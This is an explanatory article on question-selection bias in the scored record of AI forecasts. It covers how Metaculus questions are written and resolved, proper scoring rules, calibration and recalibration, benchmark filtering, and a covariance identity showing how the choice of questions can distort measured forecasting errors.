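# Question-selection bias in the record of AI forecasts

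## How a question about AI becomes a scored error

Question-selection bias distorts measurements of how well people forecast. Researchers can judge forecasters only on questions that somebody chose to write and that somebody could later answer. Those questions may be easier, harder or more one-sided than the target population, which is all the developments the researchers care about, whether or not anyone wrote a question about them. The bias is the difference between the average error on the scored questions and the average error over the target population.

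Questions about artificial intelligence come mostly from public platforms, tournaments and expert surveys. On a platform such as Metaculus, thousands of volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Tournament organisers give a fixed list of questions to participants, who often include superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Enough of these questions now have answers that one can ask whether forecasters tend to expect AI progress too late or too early. Readers may then be tempted to use the errors to correct forecasts of much larger developments.

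### From draft to resolution

An invented example shows how such an error arises. Suppose the Harrow test is a benchmark of 500 engineering problems, and the best AI system solves 55% of them at the end of 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Someone who wants to know how fast systems will improve drafts the question "Will any AI system score at least 80% on the Harrow test before 1 January 2026?"

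That draft question is not yet precise enough to publish. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require its author to define the terms, name a reliable source, and provide for edge cases and for the source disappearing. The author must therefore specify whether a developer's own report counts or only the maintainers' leaderboard, whether the system may attempt each problem ten times, and what happens if the maintainers withdraw the test. The draft should also pass a "clairvoyance test", which the guidelines credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock: someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the criteria were met. The examples that struggle to pass include whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. Checking a number on a public leaderboard takes one minute, but Metaculus rejects questions that would take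 its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge them important enough to deserve the effort.

The question writer could have asked for a number or a date about the same thing instead. The table shows all three forms, with one forecaster's answers and an invented outcome.

| Form | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Will any system score at least 80% before 1 January 2026? | 40% | Yes |
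| Numeric | What will the highest score be before 1 January 2026? | Median 76%; a 30% chance of more than 84% | 84% |
| Date | When will a system first score at least 80%? | Median March 2026; a 35% chance of a date before 14 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 |

The three forecasts express one consistent opinion, but they carry different amounts of information. A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of a threshold the outcome fell on, while a numeric answer also shows how far off the forecast was. A date question, unlike the other two, can resolve at any time, but its range may end before the event happens. When Metaculus asked when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, the question resolved as "later than 29 March 2022", the upper end of its range. Real AI questions look much like the invented ones. For example, a 2026 listing on Metaculus includes a numeric question on the highest score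 that any system will reach on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, before 2027.

Resolving a question means deciding its answer under criteria fixed in advance. On Metaculus, only administrators can do this. They can also resolve a question as ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it, when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Metaculus does not score the forecasts in either case. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the platform's historical annulment rate at roughly 8% and reports that about 30% of its yes-or-no questions resolve Yes.

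### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. For the forecaster who gave 40%:

- if the answer is Yes, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36;
- if the answer is No, the score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0 and a permanent answer of 50% earns 0.25, while probabilities picked at random average 0.33.

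Why square the difference, when one could simply award the probability given to the right answer? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the trouble with the simpler rule using a die. The chance of a six is about 17%, but under that rule a forecaster who says 5% earns 0.80 on average and an honest one earns 0.72. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if no forecaster can expect to gain by misstating a belief, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt to devise one, in 1950. A little algebra shows that it worked. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is

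*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

An honest forecast, *p* = *q*, makes the first term zero. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so no choice of *p* can reduce it.

Two other proper rules appear often. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. The continuous ranked probability score measures how far the forecaster's whole distribution was from the true number or date. It amounts to the average of the Brier scores for every threshold the answer could have crossed.

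Forecasters change their minds while a question is open, so platforms usually average their scores over time. On the Harrow question, someone who forecast 40% for the first half of the scored period and 70% for the second would have a Brier score of 0.225, the average of 0.36 and 0.09.

### Accuracy, calibration and directional error

Accuracy here means how close forecasts are to the outcomes, as measured by a proper scoring rule. Calibration means how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. Directional error is a tendency to expect AI developments later than they happen (underestimating progress) or earlier (overestimating it). A forecaster can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

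A forecaster who knows only that 30% of the questions resolve Yes, and who answers 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but the forecasts are useless for telling one event from another. A forecaster who gives 80% to a hundred events that all happen and 20% to a hundred that all fail to happen has an excellent Brier score of 0.04 but is poorly calibrated, because a fifth of the events given 80% should fail to happen.

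A Brier score therefore depends partly on the questions. Metaculus noted in a 2023 review of its own AI record that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score near 0.25 if most of the questions are close to even odds. A comparison of Brier scores from different question sets is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Proper scores discard the sign of a miss, so directional error has to be measured separately. A forecaster whose predictions of benchmark results are 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half is inaccurate but has no lean, while one who is always 3 points too low is accurate but leans consistently. On yes-or-no questions, a lean appears as a gap between the average probability and the share of events that happen, such as 40% against 55%. This gap points towards underestimated progress only if Yes stands for progress. A question on whether systems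 will *fail* to reach 80% reverses the sign, so anyone pooling questions has to turn them all the same way first. *Bias, Information, Noise*, which draws on four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, uses a model that separates improvement due to less bias, less random noise and better use of information. Shifting all forecasts by the same amount could produce only the first kind of improvement.

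### Recalibration

That shift is the simplest kind of recalibration, which means adjusting a new forecast based on the errors of past ones. Recalibration uses the outcome percentile, the point in the forecaster's distribution where the true answer fell. In the numeric Harrow question, the forecaster gave a 70% probability to scores of 84% or lower. The true score was 84%, so the outcome percentile was 70.

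One such result doesn't show that forecasts run low, since even an ideal forecaster sees three answers in ten land above the 70th percentile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcome percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 and average about 50. If past answers fell on average at the 70th percentile, the forecasts ran low, and the simplest remedy is to shift the next one up so that its old 70th percentile becomes its new median. A forecast for the following year with a median of 88% and a 70th percentile of 92% would get a new median of 92%. For dates the direction is reversed, so an event that comes sooner than expected falls at a low percentile, like the 35th in the table.

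The fuller method in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) uses all the past percentiles, not only their average. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that the original forecast gives to values up to *y*, and *G*(*p*) the share of past outcomes that fell at or below percentile *p* of their forecasts. The corrected forecast is *F\**(*y*) = *G*(*F*(*y*)). If too many past outcomes fell in the extreme tails, this formula also widens the forecast.

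The method has worked well in its own field, influenza forecasting. Rumack and his co-authors applied it, blended with the option of no correction, to 27 forecasting systems over nine seasons. It improved the average log score of almost all of them for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and of about three quarters for season-wide targets such as the week of the peak. But it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is not always true even for influenza. Some systems predict too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low while cases rise and too high while cases fall. A correction learned in the first phase would make forecasts worse in the second. The researchers therefore corrected each forecast using only errors from around the same week of other seasons. That is not possible for AI forecasts, because AI development does not repeat in seasons.

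### The forecast that people want to correct

Many readers of the AI record care most about forecasts of transformative AI. The term comes from the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition that AI could meet in several ways, such as by doing, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that readers tend to imagine a smaller change. His charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment show the Industrial Revolution as a far larger change than the Black Death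 or the two world wars.

No forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can be scored yet. A yes-or-no question with a near deadline can resolve No, but that shows only that the event had not happened by then. In November 2023, Aldred and Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters for a date in *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023). That question is open for predictions until 2050 and is scheduled to resolve in 2100.

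Vague wording also delays scoring. Karnofsky granted that both of his definitions leave room for judgment, which question writers try to remove. Some organisers settle the matter by vote. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey in which panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. It also asked about the length of software task that AI systems will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, a question that needs no vote and will be ready for scoring within months.

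The errors come from scored questions, but people want to use them to correct forecasts of something outside that set. Suppose, again with invented figures, that forecasters put the median date of transformative AI at 2045 and their 30th percentile at 2036, and that past AI date questions resolved on average at the 30th percentile. Recalibration moves the median to 2036. This nine-year correction assumes that errors on test scores and product releases are a fair guide to the error on an economic upheaval. It is too large if the scored questions lean towards the fields where AI has moved fastest, and may be too small if they leave out surprises that nobody foresaw well enough to ask about.

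### Where questions drop out

Between everything that might happen in AI and the handful of errors that someone quotes, questions drop out at four stages.

1. *Never thought of.* These leave no trace to count, though the sources of ideas give a hint. Bosse and his co-authors, working at the forecasting company FutureSearch, built a system in which AI agents write questions on any subject, starting from news articles and company revenue forecasts. The authors acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology, and when they sorted the finished questions into twelve topics, none of the twelve was AI.

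2. *Thought of but not written*, or drafted and never put to forecasters. The same system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, about 11%, after removing duplicates and every question that fell short of the top mark for quality, clarity or ease of resolution. Human editors ration too. Metaculus says that it tries to approve "just enough" questions for each to get the attention it deserves.

3. *Written but not resolved.* Some questions end in annulment. In a sample of 100 that an expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, three deserved it, each because the necessary data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted their collection. Others simply remain open, among them the Metaculus questions on the arrival of general AI, which had drawn well over a thousand forecasters each and were still unresolved in the 2026 listing.

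4. *Resolved but not cited.* An analysis that drew on a subset of Metaculus's AI questions gave a Brier score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 of permanent coin-flipping, and prompted the claim that the platform's forecasts were "near chance". Over all 64 of the yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved by then, Metaculus calculated 0.207.

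## How questions about AI come to be written

A question about AI reaches forecasters only if somebody thinks it matters, the answer looks uncertain, public data can settle it by a fixed date, and enough people want to forecast it. These requirements are sensible, but each excludes a different part of the target population.

### What drafters and sponsors find important

Metaculus staff launch many of the platform's questions. Any registered user can propose others, and moderators select and edit the best proposals. Nonprofits and government agencies also work with Metaculus on tournaments about topics that matter to their decisions. Metaculus gives priority to artificial intelligence, among other subjects, so AI questions are published more easily than most.

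Metaculus's guidelines tell question authors to explain why a question is interesting or important, and recommend quoting predictions by public figures or institutions to show it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of several hundred AI experts, draws its questions from similar material. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources as academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of leading AI figures, the research team's past work, an advisory board and the respondents. All of these sources favour developments that somebody has already discussed.

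Some questions are hard to get approved even when everyone agrees that the subject matters. Metaculus discourages questions that would give someone a motive to commit a harmful act, that spread dangerous information, or whose forecasts could themselves bring about or prevent the event. Its moderators' approval checklist also calls for two people to review any highly controversial topic. A question about a mathematics test would easily meet these rules, but one about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could conflict with several of them, although Metaculus allows some exceptions where the public interest is clear.

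### What looks uncertain

Organisers want questions whose answers they cannot guess. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly contest with Metaculus, which drew more than 4,500 forecasters to 33 questions in 2025. For the 2026 contest, the blog's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* invited questions about any objective outcome that "might or might not happen" during the year. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute had question writers move thresholds or drop conditions whenever a Yes or a No looked too likely.

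In the invented Harrow example, where the best system scores 55%, nobody would ask whether any system will reach 56% within a year, or 100% within a week. The record therefore contains little evidence on how forecasters handle near-certain or very unlikely outcomes.

Do drafters then pick developments that are just about to happen? If they did, most questions would resolve Yes. In fact Metaculus reports that 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve No, which fits the share of Yes answers given earlier. In a tournament that it ran for forecasting bots in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. (Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have the opposite problem. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out, journalists rarely report that something unsurprisingly failed to happen.)

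Across the whole platform, then, most of the developments drafters choose do not happen by the deadline. The 70% figure covers every subject, though, and AI questions may differ. Drafters may still favor developments that are much closer to happening than average, since surely far less than 30% of what could conceivably happen in a given year does happen.

A question's deadline strongly affects how it is likely to resolve. Suppose a development that has not yet arrived has a 10% chance of arriving each quarter. A question about it has a 10% chance of resolving Yes if the deadline is three months away and a 57% chance if it is two years away. Thresholds have a similar effect. If the top Harrow score ends the year at 84%, questions about 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% produce one Yes and three Nos, even if systems gained 29 points that year. The share of Nos is also not enough to tell whether forecasters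 erred in one direction, which requires the probabilities they gave.

### What public data can settle

According to the Metaculus guidelines, the best source for resolving a question is numerical data that a reliable body publishes regularly. The approval checklist warns against questions that cannot be tied to concrete actions or information. It also warns against questions that depend on whether a person or group uses particular words, unless those words are formal or well-defined terms. A question on whether a company will announce that it has built "AGI" has both faults. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

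Question writers can break a vague subject into parts. For the decline of the United States as a world power, Metaculus suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings, whether the dollar will lose its position as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. Someone could forecast all three well and still be wrong about American power. AI questions often rely on similar proxies, with test scores used for general ability and investment totals for economic effect. *Predictions as public works project*, also from Metaculus, includes "Are we using a good proxy?" among the questions to settle before a forecast can be useful.

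Platforms differ in how strict they are. *Long list of AI questions* separates out the questions it considers impossible to resolve with reasonable effort. It says that fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus than Manifold Markets, a prediction market with more of an "anything goes" attitude. It also words many of them for a "resolution council", a panel that would make a subjective judgment. A council makes it possible to include questions that no public data could settle, provided that somebody is willing to do the work.

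Fixed resolution dates exclude slow developments. The Astral Codex Ten contest uses questions that resolve by the end of the year, which makes it easier to award prizes but rules out questions about the 2030s. Paleka and his co-authors warn that choosing questions that resolve within an evaluation period can worsen any existing skew in a platform's topics.

### What draws forecasters

Metaculus sorts questions by activity by default, so a question that attracts predictions, comments and upvotes moves up the page, where more people see it. Popularity can also affect which questions get written. In *What questions would you like to see forecasts on*, a volunteer moderator offered to turn other people's ideas into Metaculus questions, choosing them by upvotes and by how easily they could be made precise.

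Paleka and colleagues observe that platform questions often concern whatever competitive forecasters find interesting. In a comment headed *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, one commenter writes that contestants look for questions where they have an advantage over their rivals, and that fewer people take on the intrinsically uncertain ones. This is one person's impression, but contestants do have an incentive to choose this way.

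Popular questions can also be slow to resolve, despite the demand for quick answers. McCaslin and colleagues noted that three of the top five questions on Metaculus on 25 July 2024 were about AI. One was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other two were about the state of the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so they attracted a lot of attention without adding anything to the scored record. Later analyses may also leave out unpopular questions. When the same researchers collected platform questions for their study, they excluded every Manifold question with fewer than 50 traders because many of those were duplicates or of low quality.

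### Benchmarks, the commonest raw material

Benchmark scores meet all these requirements. Developers and policymakers care about them, nobody knows next year's top score, the answer will appear on a public leaderboard, and forecasters can track the scores from month to month. But a question about a benchmark also reflects the choices of the people who made the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design of a reasoning benchmark, which combines text-only tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can solve in several hours but on which AI systems cannot yet match them. Benchmark makers also have their own views on what matters. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that broader questions about economic impact and the drivers of AI capabilities guide much of the group's work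 on benchmarks.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark whose organisers selected questions that AI models fail. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe the test, which has 2,500 academic questions with short, checkable answers, in the Nature paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Several leading AI models tried each question before it was submitted, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question was accepted only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Human reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. The organisers write that the resulting low scores are "partially by design".

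Removing the questions that current models can answer can mislead someone who writes a forecast in the week of a benchmark's release, because later scores may rise much faster than ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contributors draft 1,000 questions and the best current model can answer 400. The organisers remove those 400, so the model scores zero on the 600 that remain. A rival model that also answers 400 of the original 1,000, including 40 that the first model missed, scores 40 out of 600, or about 7%, even though it is no better overall. A successor that can answer 500 of the 1,000, including 140 that the first model missed, scores 23%. The published score has then risen from zero to 23%, while ability on the full pool has risen from 40% to 50%.

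The real models started above zero, with GPT-4o scoring 2.7% and o1 scoring 8.0%. The organisers attribute these scores to noise, since a model may guess wrong on one attempt and right on the next, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. Better models no doubt account for much of that rise, but the filter may account for some of it, and developers of later models also had access to the published questions.

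A forecaster who takes the opening score as a fair measure of ability will therefore probably predict too low a score for the following year. That miss would enter the record as underestimated AI progress, though part of it came from misunderstanding how the test was made. This supports the view that the record exaggerates how far forecasters underestimate AI, but only if forecasters overlook the filter. They could also predict too high a score, by assuming that AI will master a heavily filtered exam as quickly as an older test that kept its easy questions.

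Some benchmarks take much longer than others to saturate, meaning that scores become too high to distinguish the best systems. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023, which took two years. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises the possibility that some benchmarks will saturate before their makers finish them. Once a benchmark has saturated, question writers have to move to one that systems still fail, so they keep choosing benchmarks where scores have plenty of room to rise.

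The record captures much less of the progress that is hard to grade. Humanity's Last Exam says that even a high score on it would not by itself demonstrate the ability to do autonomous research. Epoch AI suggests several ways to address this, all of which take more time and money. Benchmark makers could use images. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked which step of the manual first used each one, top models got around 40%. Benchmark makers could also use human judges, as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did when its official judges marked AI solutions. Or they could set mathematics problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. The record makes progress look faster than it is if AI improves more slowly on hard-to-grade work than on exams, and it misses the largest advances if they come in research.

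### Questions chosen for what they would reveal

The most popular questions are not necessarily the ones whose answers would change anybody's mind. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and her co-authors tried another way of finding questions. They started from one distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the probability of extinction and then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would change the estimate considerably. A team of writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

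The researchers measured how informative each question was by its "value of information". If *c* is the event that the question asks about, this is

*P*(*c*) × *D*(Yes) + (1 − *P*(*c*)) × *D*(No),

where *D* measures how far the forecaster's probability of extinction would move after each answer. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.) Dividing by the largest possible value, which only a question that settled the matter completely would reach, gives a percentage. Suppose that a forecaster puts extinction at 1% and would raise this to 5% after a certain kind of AI disaster. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, the question scores about 9%. If it has a 0.1% chance, the question scores less than 0.1%, however alarming the disaster would be.

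Eight superforecasters made one-minute judgments on all 75 questions, then gave more careful forecasts on most of a final group of 13. In a later survey, seven of them rated the rest of that group along with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. There were ten platform questions in total. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The best interview question, on AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. No platform question scored above 0.28%, and the scores for those about AI-made films and about language models playing chess rounded to zero.

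The interview questions and platform questions also differed in subject. The researchers sorted all the interview questions and 265 platform questions by topic, counting a question under every topic it fit. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Topic | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and economics | 24% | 33% |
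| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

These results come from only eight people, a very small sample, and all of them put the probability of extinction below 1%. Of the questions experts rated, the one they found most informative was whether aligned artificial general intelligence would still be lacking in 2070. It scored 14.71% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The researchers add that the forecasters often struggled at first to give logically coherent conditional forecasts, and that nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are. The scores therefore measure how much people expect to learn, which may differ from how much they would learn.

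The comparison also favoured the interview questions. Several of them reached the final group because the same superforecasters had already rated them highly, whereas the platform questions were chosen mainly for their popularity. As a check, the researchers included two questions picked at random from the lower-rated half of the interview set. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, while the platform questions averaged 0.12%. Interviews may produce a few excellent questions without producing better questions in general.

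The interview set doesn't represent the target population either. The researchers found their experts through funders and their own networks, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, so their interest in harms and alignment is to be expected. The topic shares still give some idea of what a record built on platform questions leaves out. The method is also expensive, and the researchers suspect that its complex questions are less fun to forecast.

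### The answers on offer

A question's answer choices can also carry assumptions. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

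In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that no scenario described little or no progress. People who expected stagnation had to choose "slow", and calling so much progress slow might have raised everyone's expectations. The original report added to the problem by summarising the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, with few improvements. One of its authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that a fuller set of scenarios would have demanded more of respondents.

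Part of this dispute was about how capable AI already was. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", while the report's author said that some people believed it had already arrived. The panel saw only one version of the wording, so its effect on the answers is unknown. Wording can matter, though. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events. The report's author considered this a difficulty specific to measuring very small probabilities. The three options also limit what can be learned from the eventual result. If AI stagnates completely, the best match is still "slow", and the score will not show how far progress fell short of that scenario.

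A second problem was that the original report presented the 23% as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, when the question had asked about the panel's future votes. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), showed why these differ. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The expert's best answer is 36% if the organisers score by squared error and 20% if they score by absolute error, and neither matches the expert's actual probability of 23%. At least one superforecaster who took the survey later admitted to misreading the question.

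The organisers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". They defended the format by saying that a vote gives them something to score in 2030, when people may still disagree about what happened. They argued that each of their main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that an error in one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest, but noted that only a handful of the 18 dealt with AI progress broadly. The proposed remedy was to ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, which nobody can score objectively, and to add separate, scoreable questions about how the panel will vote.

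## How the choice of questions changes a measured error

Question writers are much more likely to ask about benchmarks than about developments that are slow or hard to measure. This distorts the average error only if forecasters do better or worse on benchmarks than on everything else. A short formula from survey statistics gives the size of the distortion. The choice of questions could make even a perfect forecaster look biased, depending on what the people choosing the questions knew.

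### The covariance identity

Let *e* be the forecasters' error on one development, measured in years as the date it happened minus the date they expected. A negative error means the development came earlier than expected. If nobody wrote a question about the development, *e* is the error forecasters would have made had somebody asked. Let *w* be the development's chance of being covered by a scored question, divided by the average chance across the whole target population, so that *w* averages 1 over that population. A development with *w* = 3 is three times as likely as average to be covered, and one with *w* = 0 is never covered.

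Write E for an average over the target population. Developments enter the question set in proportion to *w*, so the expected average error on the question set is E[*we*]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since E[*w*] = 1,

Cov(*w*, *e*) = E[*we*] − E[*w*]E[*e*] = E[*we*] − E[*e*],

and therefore

average error on the question set = average error over the target population + Cov(*w*, *e*).

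The covariance is the question-selection bias. It is zero if every development is equally likely to get a scored question, or if forecasters make the same error on every development, however unevenly the questions are selected.

To see how much the choice of questions can distort a measured error, suppose that there are three types of AI development, and that every development of a given type misses its forecast date by the same amount.

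| Type | Error in years | Share of target population | Share of questions | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | −2 (early) | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Adoption by businesses | +1 (late) | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Physical tasks | +1.5 (late) | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |

Over the target population, the average error is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55, so developments arrive about half a year late. On the question set, it is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = −1.05, so they arrive about a year early. The difference, −1.6 years, is the covariance, and it reverses the conclusion. Although every error in the scored record is genuine, someone who used the record to move every forecast 1.05 years earlier would increase the average error over the target population from 0.55 to 1.6 years.

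The bias can just as easily run the other way. Suppose the example has a fourth type of development, surprises that nobody foresaw well enough to ask about, which make up a fifth of all developments and arrive ten years earlier than forecasters would have said. Forecasts in the question set are still 1.05 years early on average, but the population average is now 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.56, or 1.56 years late. The record therefore understates how far forecasters underestimate AI. The identity allows either direction of bias, so choosing between them requires some idea of the errors on questions that nobody asked.

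Statisticians know the identity from the study of large datasets that nobody drew at random. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives it as the covariance between a value and the fact of being in the sample, divided by the fraction of the population sampled. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the gap into three factors. With *N* developments, *n* of which have scored questions, they are

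- the correlation between having a scored question and the error;
- √((*N* − *n*)/*n*), which grows as the question set covers less of the population;
- the standard deviation of the errors.

In the three-type example, suppose one development in a hundred gets a scored question. The second factor is then 9.95 and the third is 1.29 years, so a correlation of only −0.12 produces the whole 1.6-year gap. Few people would notice such a weak correlation by reading a list of questions.

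Writing more questions of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. With 100 questions in the proportions of the table, the usual 95% margin of error around −1.05 is about 0.29 years. With 10,000 questions it is about 0.03 years, but the estimate is still 1.6 years from the truth. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this effect, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

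### When writers choose on what forecasters can see

In the example, the forecasters really were wrong about benchmarks. A forecaster who was right about every type of question would have scored well on either set.

To see why, let *x* stand for everything the forecaster knows about a development, including its type, the threshold and the deadline. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the probability *p* to developments that happen in a share *p* of cases with the same *x*. Now suppose that someone writes questions using only information contained in *x*. Among developments with the same *x*, the writer has no way to favour the ones that will happen. The share of Yes answers among the chosen ones is therefore still *p*:

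E[outcome − *p* | *x*, chosen] = E[outcome | *x*] − *p* = 0.

This holds for every *x*, so it holds for any mixture. This forecaster would look calibrated even on a question set made up entirely of benchmarks.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a more general result about forecasts made one after another, such as daily forecasts of rain in Denver. Each day, someone decides whether to include tomorrow in a test of the forecaster, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster already knows. The rule could pick days after rain, or days with a forecast close to 30%. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent must be certain that, as the chosen days accumulate, the average forecast and the share of rainy days will converge. The theorem is about the forecaster's own expectations, so it does not guarantee that the two will actually converge. Dawid remarked that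 real forecasts are rarely well calibrated, and regarded the forecaster's required certainty as a problem for the theory of rational belief.

Being calibrated on average does not give a forecaster this protection. A forecaster might expect benchmark results two years too late and everything else half a year too early. If benchmarks make up 20% of the target population, these errors cancel. If they make up 70% of a question set, developments in that set arrive an average of 1.25 years earlier than forecast. The forecaster's error on benchmarks is real, but the set has too few other questions to offset it.

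A calibrated forecaster can also be wrong by chance, and on AI questions the error may be very large. Dawid's forecaster learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. AI forecasters often have many questions open at once, and one advance in training methods can push dozens of them towards Yes. If a forecaster rightly gives 50% to each of 100 questions and the outcomes are independent, the share of Yes answers typically lands about 5 points from 50%. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the share typically lands about 23 points away. Errors from a year of unexpectedly fast progress are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting lean than they would be if the outcomes were independent.

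### When the choice depends on the answer

This protection disappears if the outcome can affect which questions count. Dawid observed that someone who chose the days after seeing the weather could include only dry ones, and any forecaster who had given rain a nonzero probability on those days would then look miscalibrated.

Less extreme filters also do harm. Take developments to which a perfect forecaster gives the probability *p*. Let *a* be the chance that a development reaches the scored record if it happens, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the share of Yes answers in the record is

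*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For any *p* between 0 and 1, this equals *p* only when *a* = *b*. If events that happen are twice as likely to reach the record as events that don't, a well-calibrated forecaster's 30% forecasts will appear to come true 46% of the time, and the forecaster will seem to underestimate progress by 16 points.

The same thing can happen when a question writer has information that forecasters lack. Suppose the writer of the invented Harrow question has heard that an unreleased model does very well on the test. The writer doesn't know the answer, but is more likely to ask when the answer will be Yes, so *a* is larger than *b*. Forecasters who know how writers behave can treat the question's existence as evidence and raise their forecast from 30% to 46%.

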